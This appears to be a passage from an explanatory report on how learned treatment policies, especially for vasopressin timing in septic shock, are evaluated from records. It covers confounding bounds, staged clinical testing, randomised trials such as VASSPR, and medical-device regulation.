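In artificial decision processes designed so that neglected actions were beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that needed the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value helped identify the unreliable claims, since only 3% of the claims that could withstand more than half of the largest possible hidden benefit were wrong.

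#### Errors from estimated probabilities

A real benchmark has to estimate the probabilities for supported treatments too. When Alif and colleagues did this in the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of certified claims were wrong, and most of these compared two policies that used only supported treatments. The method gives each of these policies a single value with no margin for sampling error, so it certifies even a tiny difference.

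With 2,000 simulated patients, for example, five policies appeared to beat another, with average values of 0.444 to 0.453 against 0.440. Their true values were 0.364 to 0.422 against 0.431, and all 89 of their certified wins were wrong. Searching for the highest estimated value probably selected policies whose values were overestimated, as in the stroke study.

Widening the intervals by resampling patients reduced the errors from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven sets of simulations, but also reduced the share of certified comparisons from 80.2% to 49.6%. Alif and colleagues then tried intervals with a real 95% guarantee. These always contained the true value, but in the sepsis simulator they covered 94% of the possible range on average and certified no comparisons.

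The way analysts grouped patients caused further errors. When Alif and colleagues hid the simulated patients' diabetes from the benchmark, 43.7% of certified claims were wrong, compared with 7.5% when it was visible. None of the bounds on rare treatments accounts for this, because they all assume the recorded state is complete.

### Bounds for confounding

Analysts can also ask how strong confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, measure its strength by a number $\Gamma$. Take two patients with the same recorded history $h$ but different values, $u$ and $u'$, of some unrecorded factor. Their odds of receiving treatment $a$ instead of $a'$ can differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$:

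$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma$$

If $\Gamma=1$, the unrecorded factor has no influence on treatment. If $\Gamma=2$, it can at most double the odds.

In the earlier example with hidden severity, patients recovered in 34% of 500 months with the drug and 46% of 500 months without it. To find the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, we need to know how often patients would have recovered with it in the 500 untreated months. For a single decision, the limit on $\Gamma$ implies that the odds of recovery with the drug in those months are between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times the odds in the treated months. With $\Gamma=6$, this recovery rate could be from 8% to 76%. Averaging it with the 34% in treated months gives 21% to 55% for the policy of always treating.

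| $\Gamma$ | Recovery if always treated | Recovery if never treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 46% |
| 1.65 | 29% to 40% | 40% to 52% |
| 6 | 21% to 55% | 29% to 65% |
| True rate | 50% | 30% |

The apparent advantage of withholding the drug disappears at $\Gamma=1.65$, when the intervals first touch. Statisticians call this threshold the design sensitivity. Doctors in the example gave the drug in 10% of mild months and 90% of severe ones, so the true $\Gamma$ was 81. An analyst who asked them how much they relied on unrecorded signs would have had good reason to reject the conclusion that withholding the drug was better. But an analyst can't determine $\Gamma$ from the records alone, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with help from the doctors who made the decisions.

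#### Confounding at every decision

Over many decisions, weak confounding can greatly bias the estimated value of a policy. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment does nothing. A coin flip before treatment determines whether a patient will do well, and doctors can see the result. With $\Gamma=2$, they treat patients who will do well 59% of the time and the others 41% of the time. Among patients treated at every one of $T$ decisions, those who do well outnumber the others by $\Gamma^{T/2}$ to 1. After 14 decisions, this ratio is 128 to 1, so constant treatment appears to succeed in 99% of cases instead of the true 50%. Never treating would appear to fail in 99% of cases.

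Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where confounding affects only one decision. Their example is the decision whether to give a sepsis patient antibiotics on arrival. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay the sepsis diagnosis and affect survival. Later treatment, however, follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

A crude lower bound for such a case divides every positive reward by $\Gamma$. This is too pessimistic because if the unrecorded factor means some patients should count for less, others must count for more. Namkoong and colleagues add this constraint and find the worst case by regression. In a simulation with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them for any $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the crude bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

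These results depend on the later decisions being free of confounding. That is harder to believe for vasopressors, because doctors adjust them at the bedside for many hours. Namkoong and colleagues also found estimation difficult beyond ten steps because of poor overlap.

The width of the bounds also depends on how long the unrecorded factor lasts. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) develops bounds for factors that change independently at every step, such as a brief fluctuation in a patient's condition. Modelling the transitions makes these bounds narrower. But when the factor persists, as heart failure does, the paper finds that existing methods give extremely wide bounds.

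Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study processes that continue indefinitely. They search over all visit ratios consistent with both the records and the assumed strength of confounding. With enough data, the lowest and highest policy values from these ratios converge to the narrowest interval the assumptions allow. Finding these values is a difficult optimization problem, so Kallus and Zhou approximate them in practice. A search that misses the true extremes produces an interval that is too narrow.

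### When intervals are too wide to decide

One objection to bounds is that a hospital has to choose some treatment, and an interval covering most of the possible range doesn't help it choose. This objection applies to the intervals with guaranteed coverage in Alif and colleagues' simulations, because those intervals certified nothing. An analyst could have predicted, without calculating the intervals, that 2,000 or even 10,000 patients were too few for such a method.

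A single number doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the sepsis simulator with true probabilities, the mean rule still ranked the policies in most of the comparisons that Alif and colleagues had been unable to certify, but 60.5% of those rankings were wrong. The terminate rule was wrong in 15.7%, partly because neglected treatments in this simulator are usually harmful. In the artificial processes where neglected treatments were beneficial, the mean rule ranked policies better than the terminate rule did.

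Intervals are less clearly better when an analyst has to estimate the probabilities. Alif and colleagues also tried ranking policies by the midpoints of their intervals, keeping only the comparisons with the largest gaps. When this simple rule produced as many claims as the certificates, 8.1% of its claims were wrong, compared with 10.6% for the certificates. The certificates' advantage is that they separate claims that depend on guesses about rare treatments from those that don't.

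Overlapping intervals can still support a decision. Restricted BCQ has a value of 0.803, and unrestricted BCQ has a value between 0.705 and 0.838. Leaving sampling error aside, choosing the restricted version could lower survival by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the other, while choosing the unrestricted version could lower it by up to 9.8. A hospital that wanted to limit its worst mistake would choose the restricted version, even though it can't tell from the records which is better.

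The reason an interval is wide also shows what information is missing. If the main reason is sampling error, data from more patients treated in the usual way will narrow the interval. If the reason is confounding, the hospital needs to record what its doctors are responding to. If the reason is rare doses, an analyst can list the states in which the policy chooses them and count the patients affected in each state. A few combinations of state and dose might account for most of the 13.3% of patients in the BCQ example, and doctors could then judge whether those doses are worth studying or the policy should avoid them.

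## What has to be tested on people before deployment

If a policy's value is uncertain because clinicians rarely gave the doses it recommends, the missing evidence has to come from patients who receive those doses. A hospital can collect it in steps, starting with one that changes nobody's treatment and ending with a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance.

### Silent running

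During silent running, a computer calculates the policy's recommendations for current patients, but clinicians don't see the recommendations. The hospital learns whether measurements reach the computer in time, how often the recommendations differ from the clinicians' decisions, and whether patients still resemble those in the old records.

Silent running can also detect change over time. Suppose a model built from old records predicts that 80% of patients will survive under usual care, but only 76% of the next 1,000 do. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so the patients or their care has probably changed.

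A correct prediction is less informative. In the earlier example with hidden severity, the analyst's estimate for usual care was right even though the conclusion about the drug was wrong. Silent running would confirm the estimate without correcting the mistake, because it only adds records of the same confounded decisions. It also can't create overlap where there is none, though it can show where overlap is missing.

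These limits matter most for policies that differ greatly from current practice. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy, from the OVISS project. Doctors usually treat septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with very low blood pressure, using the vasopressor norepinephrine. The policy specifies each hour whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The researchers trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

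The study is entirely retrospective, so no patient received treatment because of the policy. In the records from the other hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the policy would have given it to 87%. So at least 56% of patients did not receive vasopressin but would have under the policy. Silent running would quickly identify similar patients, but it wouldn't show how they would have done on the drug.

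Patients whose treatment matched the policy had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. Weighted importance sampling also favoured the policy. But the analysis left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, both of which could affect treatment and survival.

Kalimouttou and colleagues included several checks for confounding. One tested whether matching the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered time block rather than an even-numbered one, which no treatment should affect. A link would indicate an error in the analysis, but finding no link would be little evidence against confounding by hidden severity, because severity affects whether patients die but not whether they die in an odd-numbered block.

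### Advice that clinicians can reject

In the next step, clinicians see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. This tests how clinicians respond to the policy, which old records can't show. If they write down why they reject a recommendation, their reasons may also reveal information missing from the policy's data. When they accept a dose they wouldn't have chosen themselves, they add some overlap between the treatments in the data and those the policy recommends.

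But comparing patients by whether clinicians followed the advice reintroduces confounding. Suppose the advice doesn't affect anyone's survival. Half the patients are mild cases, of whom 10% die, and half are severe cases, of whom 50% die. If clinicians follow the advice for 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, mortality is 24% when they follow it and 43% when they don't.

A hospital's records show a gap of similar size for a simple written protocol. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reviews 155 patients treated in 2023. The protocol was to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed it and 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment for recorded severity and other differences, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when clinicians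 didn't follow the protocol (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85). The study is retrospective, and de Nadal warns that it can't establish cause.

Clinicians departed from this protocol in 37% of patients, so a hospital shouldn't expect them to always follow a computer's more complicated advice. The OVISS policy typically starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, which would break the protocol. Yet following either the policy or the protocol was associated with lower mortality. These findings don't strictly conflict, because about two thirds of the departures from the protocol were failures to start vasopressin at 0.25 or above. But, as with the AI Clinician, doctors may have departed from the protocol mainly when patients were doing badly.

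In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took through this step and the next a learned policy that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained the policy on the records of 12,981 patients, partly by imitating clinicians and partly by trying doses on a simulated patient learned from those records.

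The first test compared the policy's doses with an expert panel's for 40 past patients. The average difference was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. This measures agreement with experts, not benefit to patients, so a policy that chose better doses than the experts would score worse for differing from them.

Endocrinologists then reviewed 40 recommended treatment plans at the bedsides of 20 patients. They found about 70% acceptable at first. At a second review, at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% for treatment, more than at the first review. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. But doctors who trust a system more may check it less carefully, and the adoption rate alone can't show whether they were right to accept the advice.

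### Small supervised studies

The same researchers then tested the policy for five days on 16 hospital patients. Physicians supervised the treatment and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time in the target range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below the target range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Unlike the earlier comparisons, this study observed what happened when patients received the recommended doses, so it could have revealed large, rapid harms. But it had no control group, and the patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so their glucose would probably have fallen under the physicians' own dosing too. The study therefore can't confirm the advantage that the researchers had estimated by applying weighted importance sampling to records.

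None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low blood glucose. But if 17% of such patients would have one, a group of 16 would include none about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 patients with no episodes.

Insulin is also easier to test on a few people than vasopressors are. Glucose responds within hours, and doctors can correct most bad doses, so each patient provides many useful measurements. Survival provides only one measurement per patient. If 40% of patients with septic shock die, the mortality rate in a study of 16 has a standard error of 12 percentage points. A study that small could reveal practical problems with a sepsis policy, but it couldn't show whether the policy saves lives.

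### How randomisation creates overlap

Randomisation deals with both hidden severity and missing overlap. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 relapsed months were mild and half were severe. If doctors now flip a coin to decide whether to give the drug, about 250 mild and 250 severe months begin with it. Patients recover in 175 of those mild months and 75 of the severe ones, or 50% overall. Without the drug, they recover in 125 mild months and 25 severe ones, or 30%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the drug's true benefit, and doctors can measure it without recording severity.

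Assigning one of two treatments by coin flip gives each a known probability of 0.5, so evaluating a policy that always chooses one of them needs a weight of only 2. Flipping a coin at each of 14 decisions would raise the weight to 16,384. Micro-randomised trials of phone apps can randomise hundreds of decisions because people's states recur and analysts can weight single steps. A trial in intensive care can instead randomise each patient once, between two complete treatment rules. The weight then stays at 2 however long the patient stays, but the trial directly evaluates only those two rules.

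Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe VASSPR, a trial comparing two rules for when to start vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. One rule is to start it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The other is to wait until that dose reaches 0.4. Each hospital was randomly assigned its first rule and then switched rules every month. Patients keep the rule that was in use when they entered the trial.

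Switching between the two rules every month protects the comparison from gradual changes in care and from seasonal differences, since both rules are in use throughout the year. But doctors who get used to starting vasopressin early in one month may keep doing so in the next, which would make the two rules look more alike than they are.

VASSPR creates overlap only for norepinephrine doses between its two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4. In the OVISS records, the middle half of the doses at which the learned policy would start vasopressin ran from 0.08 to 0.45, so at most half fall within the trial's range. The policy also uses the patient's organ failure and other measurements. VASSPR can therefore test whether earlier vasopressin helps on average, but not whether the learned policy starts it in the right patients.

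#### Ethical limits

Doctors can ethically randomise patients only between treatments they consider acceptable. The usual standard is equipoise, meaning experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The timing of vasopressin meets this standard. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* notes that the 2021 international guideline suggests starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5, based on expert practice rather than randomised evidence. Peltan and colleagues chose thresholds within the range doctors already use.

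If doctors never give a dose because they have good reason to think it harmful, a trial can't ethically assign patients to it just to fill a gap in the records. But if they avoid it only out of habit, a trial may be justified. The intervals discussed earlier can help identify the doses most worth testing, but they can't show whether a dose is safe enough to try.

Clinicians must also be free to depart from the assigned treatment. In VASSPR, they can skip vasopressin or start it at another dose. The main analysis still counts every patient in the group they were assigned to, because removing those whose doctors departed from the rule would bring back confounding. If doctors often override the rule for the sickest patients, the trial will provide little evidence about those patients. An independent board reviews VASSPR's safety data every six months and can recommend stopping the trial.

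#### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 40% of patients would die under usual care. A trial with two equal groups would need about 2,900 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 35%. For a drop to 38%, it would need about 19,000.

The VASSPR protocol assumes 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. But about 600 of these patients were expected never to reach the lower threshold, so the choice of rule couldn't affect them. To produce that overall drop, mortality among the other 1,445 would have to fall by about 7.7 percentage points. Enrolment was due to run two months longer than this calculation assumed, which would slightly improve the chance of detecting a benefit. Even so, a non-significant result wouldn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The protocol, published in November 2025, contains no results.

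A smaller trial in Cleveland tests whether software can carry out the randomisation. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a plan to enrol about 300 patients in one intensive-care unit, where the electronic health record assigns them to early or standard vasopressin. The main aim is to find out whether the two groups start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. According to MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients to Early or Late Adjunctive*, the researchers will also measure how often clinicians follow the software. A hospital would want to know this before paying for a trial with thousands of patients.

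### When trials and records disagree

Researchers have already run randomised trials on a closely related question, whether to start vasopressors early and give less fluid. One trial, ARISE FLUIDS, assigned 1,000 patients to this approach or to more fluid and later vasopressors, according to the medical blog St Emlyn's (*To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*). The outcome was the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over 90 days.

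*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, concludes from two large trials that early vasopressors don't improve survival in unselected patients. Observational studies had given conflicting answers, which the review attributes mainly to confounding by severity and to different definitions of "early". It also suggests that early vasopressors may help patients whose blood vessels have relaxed severely. A learned policy is supposed to find such differences, but a trial that finds no average benefit neither confirms them nor rules them out.

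The choice of outcome matters in trials too, because a policy could do well on a combined measure, such as days alive and out of hospital, without saving more lives. A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objects that this measure hides a higher death rate in the early-vasopressor group. The difference in deaths wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

For vasopressin, the estimates from records are more favourable than those from trials. The table converts three published results into deaths per 100 patients, assuming that 40 would otherwise die.

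| Comparison | Evidence | Deaths per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin within six hours, compared with later | Observational | 32 | 28 to 36 |
| Treatment that matched the OVISS policy, compared with treatment that didn't | Retrospective | 35 | 33 to 38 |
| Vasopressin or similar drugs, compared with treatment without them | Randomised trials | 38 | 35 to 42 |

The first result comes from ICU Management & Practice (2025) and the last from *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that calls for caution because the OVISS benefit is larger than the trials suggest. However, the three comparisons measure different things. The trials in the last row tested whether to give these drugs, and vasopressin could be more effective when timed well than it was on average. The guide notes that some subgroup analyses support this. The intervals also overlap, so the trials don't refute the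 OVISS estimate, but they give a hospital good reason to expect a smaller benefit.

The estimate may influence treatment before anyone has tested the policy. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a clinical review from May 2026, already cites OVISS among its evidence for earlier vasopressin. If doctors change their practice, later records will contain more early treatment and therefore more overlap. But doctors will still choose who gets it, so the confounding will remain. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS doesn't show that the computer makes these decisions better than clinicians. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the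 model in real clinical settings. They could randomise patients or hospitals when they introduce it, to compare treatment guided by the model with usual care.

### Choosing a policy for each new participant

Randomised tests of learned policies are easier in education, where mistakes do less harm. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose a policy for a new patient or student with almost no history. The best policy on average may be wrong for that person, who still needs treatment or teaching while more data is collected.

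Their method, First-Glance Off-Policy Selection, works as follows:

1. Divide past students into groups according to their first interactions with a computer tutor, such as how often they ask for hints.
2. Train a model on each group's records and use it to generate additional, artificial records.
3. Estimate how much each candidate policy would improve on the old one in each group.
4. Place each new student in the most similar group and choose the policy with the highest estimate there.

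For a group of $n$ students, the estimated improvement is

$$\hat D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_iG_i-G_i)$$

where $G_i$ is student $i$'s learning gain and $w_i$ is the usual importance weight. Subtracting $G_i$ compares the candidate policy with what the same students achieved under the old one.

Smaller groups make the overlap problem worse. The old policy chose at random among three forms of help for each of 12 problems, so a new policy that makes a definite choice every time would match only about one whole record in 531,000. The data covered 1,148 past students, with only 24 in the smallest group. The artificial records can fill these gaps only with the model's predictions about students who had different help.

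#### What happened in the classroom

Gao and colleagues used five semesters of records to choose among teaching policies for students, then tested those choices on 140 students in the sixth semester. The tutor randomly assigned each student one of four policies, one designed by experts and three learned by computer, which instructors had already checked and approved. The researchers then looked at how students did when their assigned policy matched the method's choice. Randomisation made this a fair comparison, which a review of records from ordinary teaching could not have been.

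The method's choices reportedly led to learning gains 208% higher than those from the experts' policy and 136% higher than those from the choices of existing methods. Its estimates were also closer to the students' actual results.

| Group | Students in the test semester | Average gain under the method's choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 17.7 | −1.7 to 37.1 |
| 2 | 92 | 13.6 | −5.2 to 32.4 |
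| 3 | 12 | 24.0 | 10.2 to 37.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 31.7 | 10.1 to 53.3 |

In the first two groups, the method only matched the best results of 18 existing methods and variations. Its advantage comes from the last two groups, where those methods chose a policy under which students' scores fell. But these two groups had 18 students in total, divided among four policies. If each policy was equally likely, about three students in group 3 and one or two in group 4 received the policy the method had chosen. Results from so few students can't establish that choosing policies by group works better.

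The study also may not be independent of HOPE, the earlier comparison of teaching policies. Both tested three learned policies and an expert one in a probability tutor, and in both the best policy's gain was about 209% higher than the expert policy's. If the two studies share a test semester, they amount to a single classroom test.

The sepsis part of the study compared just three candidate policies and used only simulated patients. With records from 2,500 patients, the method's regret was 0.042, compared with 0.066 for weighted importance sampling. With 5,000, it was 0.020 compared with 0.050. With 10,000, it was 0.016 compared with 0.019, so the advantage almost disappeared in the largest data set.

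### What regulators require

The evidence the law requires depends on what the software does and how much harm it could cause. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A dosing policy that nobody can explain would be unlikely to meet this condition. If software does count as a device, the Food and Drug Administration can approve the maker's plan for updating it and testing each update. The policy can then change after approval, but only within limits that the agency has reviewed.

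The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software in its highest risk class if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that informs vasopressor dosing fits that description. Makers of devices in this class generally have to study them on people, although there are exceptions and the study need not be randomised.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation's separate requirement for clinical evidence still applies.
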